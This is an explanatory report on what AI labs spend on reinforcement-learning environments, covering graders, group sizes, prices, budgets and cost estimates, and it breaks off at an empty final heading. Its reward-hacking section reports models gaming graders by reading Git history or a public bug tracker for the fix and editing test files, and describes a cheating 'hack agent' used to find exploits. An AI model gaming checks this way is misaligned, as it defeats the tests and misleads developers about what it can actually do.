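# What AI labs spend on reinforcement-learning environments for training agents

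## What a lab buys when it buys an environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training an AI model by trial and error. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or a second model scores the attempts. The training software then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. The current wave of this work began with OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. AI labs have since extended the method to agents, which are models that act over many steps with software tools, and to office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Models need an environment to practise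 each kind of work in, and a market has grown up to supply these environments. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them in a year.

Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at labs and at the startups that supply them. Barber and Denain distinguish environments from tasks, which labs often buy together. An *environment* is a simulated setting. It consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code, clicking a button or searching documents, and the software and files that determine what those actions do. A *task* is a prompt that sets an objective in that setting, together with a *grader* that determines whether, or how far, the model met it. The grader may be a set of automated tests, a reference answer, or another language model that applies a list of criteria. A *rollout*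 is one complete attempt at a task.

### One task, from prompt to score

Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) includes a task to fix a bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites. One of Django's form fields combines several smaller fields, and the bug makes it ignore that some of those are compulsory. Django's maintainers have already published a fix. Environment builders look for bugs that people have already fixed, because a human fix usually comes with tests that can serve as the grader.

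Such tasks have much the same parts everywhere, and Epoch AI lists them for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this design. The model receives the code from before the repair and the problem description that a maintainer would have read, but not the human repair. The grader consists of two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the repair and must still pass afterward, to catch fixes that break other code.

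To run any of this, the model needs a working computer with the right version of everything Django depends on, and much of the labour goes into setting one up. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a production system for coding tasks, identifies changing dependencies and project-specific test commands as the main source of breakage. For each snapshot of a repository, the system produces an installation script, a standard command that runs the tests and returns machine-readable results, and a container image, which is a frozen copy of the whole set-up that can be started afresh for every rollout.

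*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report from Prime Intellect, describes rollouts in which the model works in a sandbox with one tool for executing commands and another for editing files. It has up to 200 turns to read, run and edit the code. When it submits, the grader runs the repository's tests and checks whether the right ones have gone from failing to passing. If the sandbox crashes, the training software discards the rollout because the crash isn't evidence about the model.

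### Why the attempts have to differ

One score on its own gives the training software little to work with. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and what counts is how each attempt compares with the rest. The number of attempts is the *group size*. Xiaomi uses 16, and so does Nvidia in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The quantity that drives the update, the "advantage", is in its basic form

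advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the Django bug pass, scoring 1, and 12 fail, scoring 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update makes the words and commands in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi does this for 1,568 tasks at a time, or about 25,000 rollouts per training step. A whole run can use far more. The lab Reflection says one of its runs used over 100 million rollouts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

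If all 16 attempts pass, the average is 1, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 fail. *DAPO* (2025) points out that this becomes more common during training, as the model solves more of its tasks on every attempt. Its remedy, which Xiaomi also uses, is to draw extra tasks and discard the groups with uniform results. The model can still learn from a group in which every attempt passes if the scores differ. On some of its easier coding tasks, Xiaomi creates such differences by multiplying the test result by marks for the quality of the code and for how the model went about the work.

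*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of waiting for a difference. If the model passes a task with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure is

1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1.

At a pass rate of 50% that comes to 3 attempts. At 2% it is 50, and at 1% it is 100.

This partly explains the pass rates that buyers ask for. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum of around 2–3%, or a slightly looser standard of at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts (1.6% or 0.8%). Even a task with a 2% pass rate provides little to learn from in groups of 16 attempts, because about 72% of the groups will contain no success. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from about 28% to 73%, but takes four times the computing. If the pass rate is zero, it is also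 unclear whether anyone could do the task. One founder would want a person to have solved it without seeing the answer.

At the other end, a lab might drop a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. The formula doesn't explain that cutoff, since a mixed group takes fewer than four attempts at 70%, just as it does at 30%. The cutoff looks more like a rule of thumb for directing compute to harder tasks, on the view that the model has more left to learn from them.

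Difficulty depends on the model as much as on the task, and it changes during training. One interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the model could begin to solve the hardest ones later in training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's engineers remove the tasks that the starting model always passes, move from easier to harder ones during training, and measure the pass rates again when progress stalls. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, began its general tool-use stage with 10,000 tasks and kept about 2,000 after two filters, one of which removed the tasks that the model solved reliably or never. A lab that buys tasks without first trying them on its own model risks paying for many that it cannot use, and even the useful ones stop helping once the model solves them reliably.

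### Reward hacking

A grader checks something close to what the lab wants, and a model can exploit the difference to get a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. This is called *reward hacking*. In coding tasks, the answer is sometimes left in the project's history, which is kept by Git, the system programmers use to record changes. A carelessly prepared copy of a repository includes "commits" (saved changes) made after the bug report, including the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) records a model using such a commit on a Django task. The model displayed the commit with a single command, edited the function in question and checked the result. A solution found this way passes the tests and gets a perfect score, and in training the update then makes the model more likely to look up the answer next time.

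*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before the developers added defences, models read the Git history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%.

Deleting the later commits closes only one route. On the form-field bug in *MiMo-V2.6*, the model went to Django's public bug tracker and read the ticket's change history. Xiaomi's engineers now delete later commits, build logs, leftover program files and caches, and they cut the sandbox off from the network. They then ran a "hack agent", a model whose job is to cheat, on the cleaned environments. It found many exploits that they had neither seen in training nor covered in their cleanup. They repeated the cleanup and the test until the agent could not break any of the environments. They still audited rollouts throughout the training run, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. Auditing has to continue because, according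 to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), some shortcuts arise from how the model chooses to gather information, and preparation beforehand cannot remove them entirely.

Graders also make the opposite error and reject correct work. To catch both errors, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times, and an auditing agent compares its own verdict on each attempt with the grader's. Where a reference repair exists, the engineers also rerun the tests eight times to check that the results are consistent. Each round uses computing power, and often someone has to rewrite a test or a prompt. The price of an environment includes this work, and one founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

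Better models may not make the work lighter. Barber and Denain note that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, although it remained buyers' chief worry. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that sealing the Git history and restricting internet access on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by less than one percentage point. The same restrictions lowered the score of the later Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, by 14.1 points. These were benchmark runs, not training, and OpenAI's models showed no such increase. Still, a newer model may be able to exploit an environment that was secure enough for its predecessor.

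### Why nobody can say how many environments there are

A *UI gym* is a copy of a program or website, such as a spreadsheet or a shopping site, in which a model practises clicking and typing. It takes real effort to build but can then carry hundreds of tasks. Setting up a repository at a given commit is relatively easy, so a coding environment often holds just one task. Barber and Denain found that some people call each container an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection of containers. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, also counts the tasks, the tools and the grader as part of the environment.

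The published counts therefore vary widely. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 21 environments for an entire stage of training that spans mathematics, code, safety, puzzles and more. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 for software repair alone. *INTELLECT-3* has two environments for software engineering, but they use over 20,000 container images of repositories, so they would presumably number in the thousands if counted the way *GLM-5* counts.

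There is also no standard number of tasks per environment, so one count can't be converted into the other. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 4,417 general-agent tasks and 1,827 synthetic environments, or about 2.4 tasks per environment. *EnvSched* (2026) cites one collection with 953 tasks in 85 environments, about 11 each, and another with roughly 7,000 scenarios in 191, about 37 each. "A thousand environments" could mean a thousand bug repairs or several hundred thousand office chores. The task is the steadier unit, and sellers price much of this work by the task.

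### Who builds them, and what else they are good for

Some startups specialize entirely in environments. Mechanize, for example, simulates software work such as designing a feature or debugging an application and sells these simulations to leading labs, but trains no models itself. Investors are still backing newcomers such as Plato, which builds simulated jobs for agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

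They compete with firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data and can put a large workforce on a project faster than a lab could hire one. Turing built Calendar Gym, in which an agent schedules meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt named the exact calendar and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. The tasks were otherwise the same, so a good part of the difficulty, and presumably of the value, came from how someone worded the prompts.

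Labs also build environments in-house, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes turning the coding sessions of employees and outside partners into tasks, and labs increasingly use models to generate tasks. Labs combine building with buying. Xiaomi, for example, draws on its employees' requests, public collections and licensed vendors. Software companies also work with labs on environments for the companies' own products, whose quirks they know best. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, but they have not seen the terms and are inferring that the companies help build environments or tasks.

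An environment has uses besides reinforcement learning. It can serve as a benchmark if the model's weights are not updated, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a startup whose environments both train and test agents. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A lab can also collect successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This requires only one good attempt, while reinforcement learning needs a mix of good and bad ones, so it suits work for which a reliable grader is hard to write. One founder thought labs behind the frontier tend to prefer it because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. Sellers often do not know which use a customer has in mind, so they could not say how much of the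 spending on environments goes to reinforcement learning.

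## Reported budgets, contracts and prices

The billion-dollar figure comes from a September 2025 article by Stephanie Palazzolo in The Information, a technology news site, about how Anthropic and OpenAI teach models to use office software such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Cerner's health-records apps. In Barber and Denain's summary, Anthropic had "discussed" spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Discussing a budget doesn't commit a company to it, and actual spending could be much lower or higher. Secondary accounts differ on the amount. *Office AI*, an article on ForkLog, which mainly covers cryptocurrency, puts it at *up to* $1 billion and treats it as a rumour.

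ForkLog also reports, citing the same article, that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030 on RL environments and human experts combined. This category is wider than Anthropic's because it includes pay for the biologists, programmers and doctors who demonstrate how to do a piece of work. Some of the experts' work goes into environments, since they write tasks and graders, but ForkLog doesn't report how much.

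A year earlier, OpenAI had expected its data costs to fall. Weinberg (2024), in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, reported forecasts in which the cost of acquiring training data fell from $500 million, probably in 2024, to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. If the two forecasts cover similar costs, OpenAI's expectation for 2030 rose about fortyfold in a year, though part of the change may come from different definitions. But OpenAI had released its first preview of o1 only a month before Weinberg's article, and a forecast made then is unlikely to have allowed for a market in simulated offices.

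### What sellers charge

Most of the public information on prices comes from interviews Barber and Denain conducted in early 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. All the interviewees are anonymous, and many work for companies that sell environments, which gives them a reason to make demand sound strong. A price is more credible when both a buyer and a seller recognize it.

One founder had mostly seen prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single task, and a researcher at a "neolab" (a newer, smaller model developer) had seen about the same. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Wages help explain the range. ForkLog reports that about a fifth of contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, earn more than $90 an hour. At $90 an hour, $200 covers a little over two hours of an expert's time and $2,000 covers about 22 hours, leaving nothing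 for engineers, checks or profit. Mechanize estimates that a lab also spends around $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, which gives buyers a reason not to choose the cheapest tasks.

Contract sizes vary more. The founder said they often run to seven figures or more a quarter, while the neolab researcher mentioned $300,000 to $500,000, depending on the number of tasks.

The usual figure for UI gyms, about $20,000 per website, comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain repeat this figure but don't independently confirm it. At the cheap end, according to Kourabi and Patel, sellers hire overseas developers to reproduce the interface of a site like DoorDash. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Another of their interviewees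 put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A lab can combine a working copy of Slack with a browser and a code editor, then have a simulated colleague message the model halfway through a job to ask for a change.

Exclusivity also raises the price by a factor of roughly four to five, according to two founders who spoke independently to Barber and Denain. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the specialized companies sell under exclusive contracts, but nobody says whether the $200–$2,000 range is for exclusive tasks, so any calculation based on it could be off by a factor of four or five.

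These prices may already be out of date. Barber and Denain themselves expected the market to look quite different within a year.

### What a billion dollars would buy

Dividing $1 billion by the reported prices gives the following quantities.

| Purchase | Price each | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Task, bottom of the usual range | $200 | 5,000,000 |
| Task, top of the usual range | $2,000 | 500,000 |
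| Unusually complex software task | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| UI gym | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| Close copy of a product like Slack | $300,000 | about 3,300 |

If the usual price range is for non-exclusive tasks, a lab that wants exclusive ones would pay $800 to $10,000 per task and get 100,000 to 1.25 million tasks.

Copied websites alone can't account for a billion-dollar budget. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought "hundreds" of them to develop ChatGPT Agent, its tool for carrying out tasks on the web. If it bought 300 at $20,000 each, they cost $6 million, or 0.6% of such a budget. Even at $300,000 each, the price of the more expensive kind, they would cost $90 million. A lab also reuses its copies for later models, so it doesn't pay for them every year. Most of the budget would have to go on something else, presumably tasks and the people who write and check them.

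Some of this money may go on buying code. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for coding environments is so high that buyers acquire defunct startups for their private repositories. Public code yields fewer usable tasks than its volume suggests. SWE-rebench, an automated system for turning GitHub projects into tasks, started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and ended with 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. Any rival can also search the same public code, unlike a failed company's private files.

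The reported contract sizes are hard to reconcile with Anthropic spending $1 billion a year. Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen environment companies. If it divided the money equally among 12, each would receive about $21 million a quarter, well above the six or seven figures that Barber and Denain describe as common. With 24 companies, each would still receive more than $10 million a quarter. Few startups could take on that much work. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment companies, almost all of them at the seed stage (their first round of outside investment), with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. So if Anthropic did spend the money, a large part probably went to the big data firms, or to its own staff if the budget covered them.

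### How the labs buy

Kourabi and Patel describe three approaches to buying, though they present much of this as belief. Anthropic buys from many suppliers. It is often a new company's first customer, and it offers an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on how to build environments. They suspect that Anthropic wants many interchangeable suppliers so that prices fall. A lively market also attracts investors, whose money lets startups sell below cost. If that is happening, the prices above understate what environments cost to make. The drawback is that Anthropic has many suppliers to manage. Kourabi and Patel believe that it now requires most of them to use particular sandbox software and has built a platform for dealing with them.

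They believe OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall because it is developing several products at once. It is also building an in-house team to produce human data. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain had noticed "substantially more in-housing" too. As this work moves inside a lab, the cost shifts from supplier contracts to salaries, which outsiders could mistake for a fall in spending.

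Researchers on separate teams at Google DeepMind buy their own environments, mostly for coding, computer use and machine-learning research. Google has less reason to pay for imitations of office software, since it owns Docs, Sheets and Drive and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics is a bigger obstacle to using that knowledge than technology is.

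### The compute bill

Barber and Denain call environments a key bottleneck but expect spending on compute to "dwarf" spending on environments. They cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. This excludes the compute used to run models for customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives what appear to be the same forecasts, more than $9 billion for 2025 and up to $19 billion for 2026, but labels them training costs.

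OpenAI has raised this forecast repeatedly. In October 2024 it expected to spend $10 billion on training in 2026 and another $5 billion on research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. By early 2026 it expected to spend $32 billion on training that year and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The Information reported a total of $665 billion through 2030 from the same forecasts, but that figure also includes the cost of running models for customers.

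OpenAI expected to spend $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, about 11% of the roughly $9 billion it expected to spend on training that year. The share for environments alone would be smaller. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending is about 5% of OpenAI's $19 billion forecast and 3% of its $32 billion forecast, but this comparison is less fair because it mixes two companies.

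Anthropic's accounts became public on October 26, 2026, when it filed for a stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on this category in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Those six months fall within the year over which Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments. If it spent that $1 billion evenly, the half-year's share would be $500 million, or 5.6% of the compute and infrastructure expense.

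That expense probably includes running Claude for customers as well as training it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent roughly $6 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion on running models. The environment budget would therefore be more than 5.6% of Anthropic's spending on training compute alone.

When Anthropic was discussing spending $1 billion on environments, it was spending about $4.7 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, based on the first half of 2025. The environments would have added more than a fifth to that amount. Compute and infrastructure spending has since almost quadrupled, so $1 billion would now be a much smaller addition.

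EconoTimes lists no separate cost for data or environments, but its short news report omits most of the filing, which may well give one. Anthropic could certainly afford the $1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

### What sellers earn

Sellers' revenues provide a check on what labs reportedly spend, but the largest sellers supply much besides environments. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information. About 91% of that (roughly $560 million) came from makers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

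The $560 million is gross revenue. Mercor's earlier revenue figures reportedly counted everything customers paid, and SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the company pays a significant percentage to its experts. The $560 million also includes sales of other kinds of data. In a talk included in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes how its data business has grown to include RL environments. The $560 million is therefore an upper limit on what labs paid Mercor for environments in those six months, and the real amount could be far lower.

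Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, another large data firm, has annual revenue of close to $1 billion. Adding Mercor's lab revenue at its 2026 rate gives the two suppliers combined revenue of roughly $2 billion a year, most of it from AI labs. That total makes a $1 billion budget at a single large lab plausible if the budget covers experts as well as environments, but it is much weaker evidence for $1 billion on environments alone.

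Not all of the growth is new spending. Scale AI, once one of the labs' largest data contractors, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, Kourabi and Patel report. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion, and several rival labs mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted. Some of that business presumably moved to Mercor and Surge.

Fleet's revenue is a more direct measure because environments are its main product. In 2026 its annualized revenue passed $60 million, up from $1 million late the previous year, a person familiar with its fundraising talks told The Information. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter by four, so it had earned about $15 million in three months, and one large order could account for much of that. The increase still shows that demand for environments grew very quickly. But about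 17 companies with Fleet's revenue would have to sell only to Anthropic to reach $1 billion a year.

Mergers make environment sales harder to separate from a company's other sales. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune, which makes training environments, had raised money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mercor has since bought Deeptune, according to a newsletter from the investment firm Mayfield. Deeptune's sales now count towards Mercor's combined total. The purchase price went to Deeptune's owners and is not lab spending on environments.

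Funding rounds and valuations are even weaker evidence, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn later. Fleet was negotiating a valuation of around $750 million, more than 12 times its annualized revenue. Dina reports that Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from backers including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc lists Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, among the investors in Plato's $16 million round. Such backers may know what labs want to buy, but their investments are not purchases of environments. A deal that valued Scale at about $29 billion drove customers away.

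Market forecasts can mislead in a similar way. Fortune cites a ResearchAndMarkets estimate that the reinforcement-learning market was worth $11.6 billion in 2025 and will exceed $90 billion by 2034. The 2025 figure is more than 11 times what OpenAI reportedly planned to spend that year on experts and environments combined, so it must include much more than the environments AI labs buy.

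## Calculations of how many tasks labs need and what each is worth

Budgets and revenues indicate what labs spend, but not how many training tasks they could use. In the summer of 2025, Mechanize published one calculation of how many tasks labs need and another of what each is worth. Both rest on figures for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which has described the model's training in enough detail for outsiders to check the figures.

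### Ten thousand years of task-time

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, measure training material by its *model-facing task-time*, the time people would need to do all the tasks a model trains on. A task counts once, however often the model attempts it. They take R1's material to be about 600,000 maths problems at five minutes each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years.

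They round this to six years. These are years of work around the clock, and someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 25.

Barnett and colleagues estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Leading labs were using roughly a thousand times as many, 6 × 10²⁶, for pretraining. A lab that raised its RL compute to that level and changed nothing else would need a thousand times the task-time, or 6,000 years. They round this up to 10,000 and claim only that the order of magnitude is probably right.

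The assumptions are easier to see when the relationship is written out:

task-time = RL compute ÷ (passes × group size × compute per attempt at one hour of human work).

"Passes" is the number of times training goes through the whole collection. Barnett and colleagues assume that passes and group size stay near R1's levels, but say they have little data on either. Their calculation also depends on the last term staying constant, meaning that a task that takes a person twice as long takes the model twice as much computing.

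All three terms could easily rise, and any increase would reduce the number of tasks a lab needs. Doubling the group size would halve that number. Kourabi and Patel report that harder tasks generally need more rollouts. A larger model uses more operations for each token (word or piece of a word) it writes. If the new model used ten times as many operations per token as R1, the 6,000 years would shrink to 600.

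### What R1 was trained on

The figure of 600,000 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the approximate number of examples collected for supervised fine-tuning, a different stage of training. DeepSeek's engineers had a partly trained model answer each prompt several times and kept the correct answers. Several examples can come from one problem, and many are about code, not maths.

For reinforcement learning, the paper lists 26,000 maths prompts, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, or 80,000 in total. A further 66,000 general prompts, mostly about helpfulness, were used only in the last 400 steps. These figures don't quite agree with the paper's figures for R1-Zero, a sister model trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions, or 332,800 in all. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions.

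The compute figure also looks too high. DeepSeek reports using about 142,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero and R1 together. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so those hours provide at most about 5 × 10²³ operations. Training runs fall well short of the maximum. If these ran at a third of it, they used about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, and reaching 6 × 10²⁶ would take a 3,500-fold increase.

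| Distinct problems | Task-time at five minutes each | After a 1,000-fold increase | After a 3,500-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (Mechanize's figure) | 5.7 years | 5,700 years | 20,000 years |
| 208,000 (implied by 1.6 passes) | 2.0 years | 2,000 years | 7,000 years |
| 80,000 (listed reasoning prompts) | 0.76 years | 760 years | 2,700 years |

One correction raises the estimate and the other lowers it. Making both gives 2,700 to 7,000 years, so Mechanize's order of magnitude still holds, partly by luck. The figure of five minutes per problem is also a guess. R1's maths problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads, and if the average problem took a person 15 minutes, every figure in the table would triple.

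### From task-time to money

Six thousand years is about 53 million hours. If the average task would take a person eight hours, a lab would need 6.6 million tasks. At the reported $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $1.3 billion and $13 billion. The eight-hour figure is only an illustration, and both the number of tasks and the total cost depend heavily on it.

| Time a person needs per task | Tasks in 6,000 years | Cost at $200–$2,000 each | Cost per run if five runs share the tasks |
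|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 53 million | $10.5–105 billion | $2.1–21 billion |
| 8 hours | 6.6 million | $1.3–13 billion | $260 million–2.6 billion |
| 40 hours | 1.3 million | $260 million–2.6 billion | $53–530 million |
| 160 hours | 330,000 | $66–660 million | $13–130 million |

The bottom rows understate the cost of long tasks, because a month-long project is unlikely to sell for the price of an hour's work. Buyers have paid $20,000 each for unusually complex software tasks, and at that price 330,000 long tasks would cost $6.6 billion. The last column spreads the cost over several runs but leaves the number of tasks unchanged. Repeating tasks more often within a run reduces the number needed, until the model solves them reliably and stops learning from them.

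The $1 billion budget that Anthropic discussed would buy between 460 and 4,600 years of eight-hour tasks. That budget is close to Mechanize's estimate only if the tasks come from the cheap end of the market.

At usual prices, the tasks would cost more than the compute, which is a problem for Barnett and colleagues' argument that the expansion is economically efficient because compute dominates the cost of training. DeepSeek puts the cost of the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 at $284,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. A thousand times that is $284 million, and 3,500 times is about $1 billion. Both figures are below the $1.3 billion that 6.6 million tasks would cost at $200 each, the lowest usual price. Compute would dominate only if tasks cost much less than $200, or if many runs shared them. Barnett and colleagues expect the replication training they propose to make tasks cheaper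 to produce.

The same compute bill divided among 6.6 million tasks comes to $43 to $150 per task. Mechanize's second calculation gives a far higher figure.

### How Mechanize gets to $2,400

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) begin their calculation in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* with the length of a rollout, a single attempt at a task. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task produces about 20,000 tokens on average. In their experience, the newest training tasks already produced around 100,000. Because Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year, they expected about 500,000 tokens per attempt a year later.

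They price those tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. The idea is that a lab could sell the computing power instead of training with it, so the sale price is what training really costs. The rest is multiplication:

- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt
- $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 uses = $2,400 over the life of the task

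The five uses include research experiments as well as production runs, and Erdil and colleagues consider five a conservative number. With the 100,000 tokens typical when they wrote, the lifetime total is $480, which is why they say labs should already be paying around $500 per task.

They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek trained R1 with 16 attempts per question. It sampled 64 answers per question when it tested the model on two benchmarks. With 16 attempts, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five uses. Xiaomi and Nvidia also used 16 for their 2026 models, though a lab might well choose more for very hard tasks.

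The token price has held up better. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI that was close to the frontier when it was released in 2026.

### Whether expensive compute justifies expensive tasks

Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are complements: each is worth more when the other is good. A badly written task wastes the compute used on it. If that compute costs $2,400, saving money with a $100 task makes little sense. They conclude that labs should pay thousands of dollars per task, and that spending per task on data and on compute will rise in proportion.

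The first half of this is sound, but how much a lab should pay depends on how much more the model learns from a better task. Suppose a lab is choosing between a $100 task and a $2,000 task. If it spends $2,400 on compute for either one, the totals are $2,500 and $4,400, so the expensive task is the better buy if the model learns at least 1.8 times as much from it. The required ratio rises to 3.7 with $600 of compute, when the totals are $700 and $2,600, and to more than ten with $100 of compute. Erdil and colleagues do not measure this ratio. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells carefully built software tasks and the essay ends with an advertisement for engineers to build them.

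In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests a similar principle with smaller numbers. He thinks it could be reasonable for spending on an environment to be within the same order of magnitude as the cost of the compute used to train on it. He estimates that compute at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, though he isn't sure of the exact numbers.

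When a commenter asked why his figure was $1 per rollout and Mechanize's was $7.50, Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks, which need fewer tokens. He added that customers pay more than the computing costs the lab, which "can easily add a factor of 3". He accepted that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks alone.

Mechanize is right to use the sale price of the computing power if customers would have bought every token. If some chips would otherwise have stood idle or gone to other research, the cost of running them is the better measure. Dividing $2,400 by three to remove the markup gives $800, and a group size of 16 lowers that to $200.

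Greenblatt also expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because the industry knows how to buy more compute quickly but not yet how to do the same with environments. A tenth of $800 is $80 per task. That is an average, and he thought labs were more likely to pay Mechanize's prices for some high-quality environments than for typical ones.

He also guessed that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, and thought spending 5% of that on environments was not unreasonable. That would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is less than a third of what the company reportedly discussed spending on environments in 2026.

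### The price forecast against reported prices

On August 18, 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year labs would favour quality over quantity and pay "a few thousand dollars per task" for their flagship models. Greenblatt thought this price was perhaps ten or more times too high for the average environment, which would mean a few hundred dollars at most.

In early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize's figure was above this usual range, and Greenblatt's was towards the bottom of it. Mechanize's forecast may still be more accurate than this comparison suggests, because prices may have risen in the second half of the forecast period, and the reported range may leave out exclusive tasks, whose prices could well reach the forecast.

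Those prices are for tasks that labs bought. Erdil and colleagues also predicted that labs would turn away from automatically generated tasks, but published evidence from Chinese labs goes against this prediction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, describes separate agents that design a coding task, set up its container, attempt it, inspect it for flaws and repair it. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness.

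Generated tasks can be very cheap. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares several ways to have a language model write environments, and each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 that passed verification. Even at $15 per million tokens, that is at most 43 cents per environment, excluding the cost of engineers and the machines that run the tests. A lab that mixes such tasks with bought ones pays far less per task on average than the market price, even if it pays thousands of dollars for the best ones.

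### How many tasks published runs use

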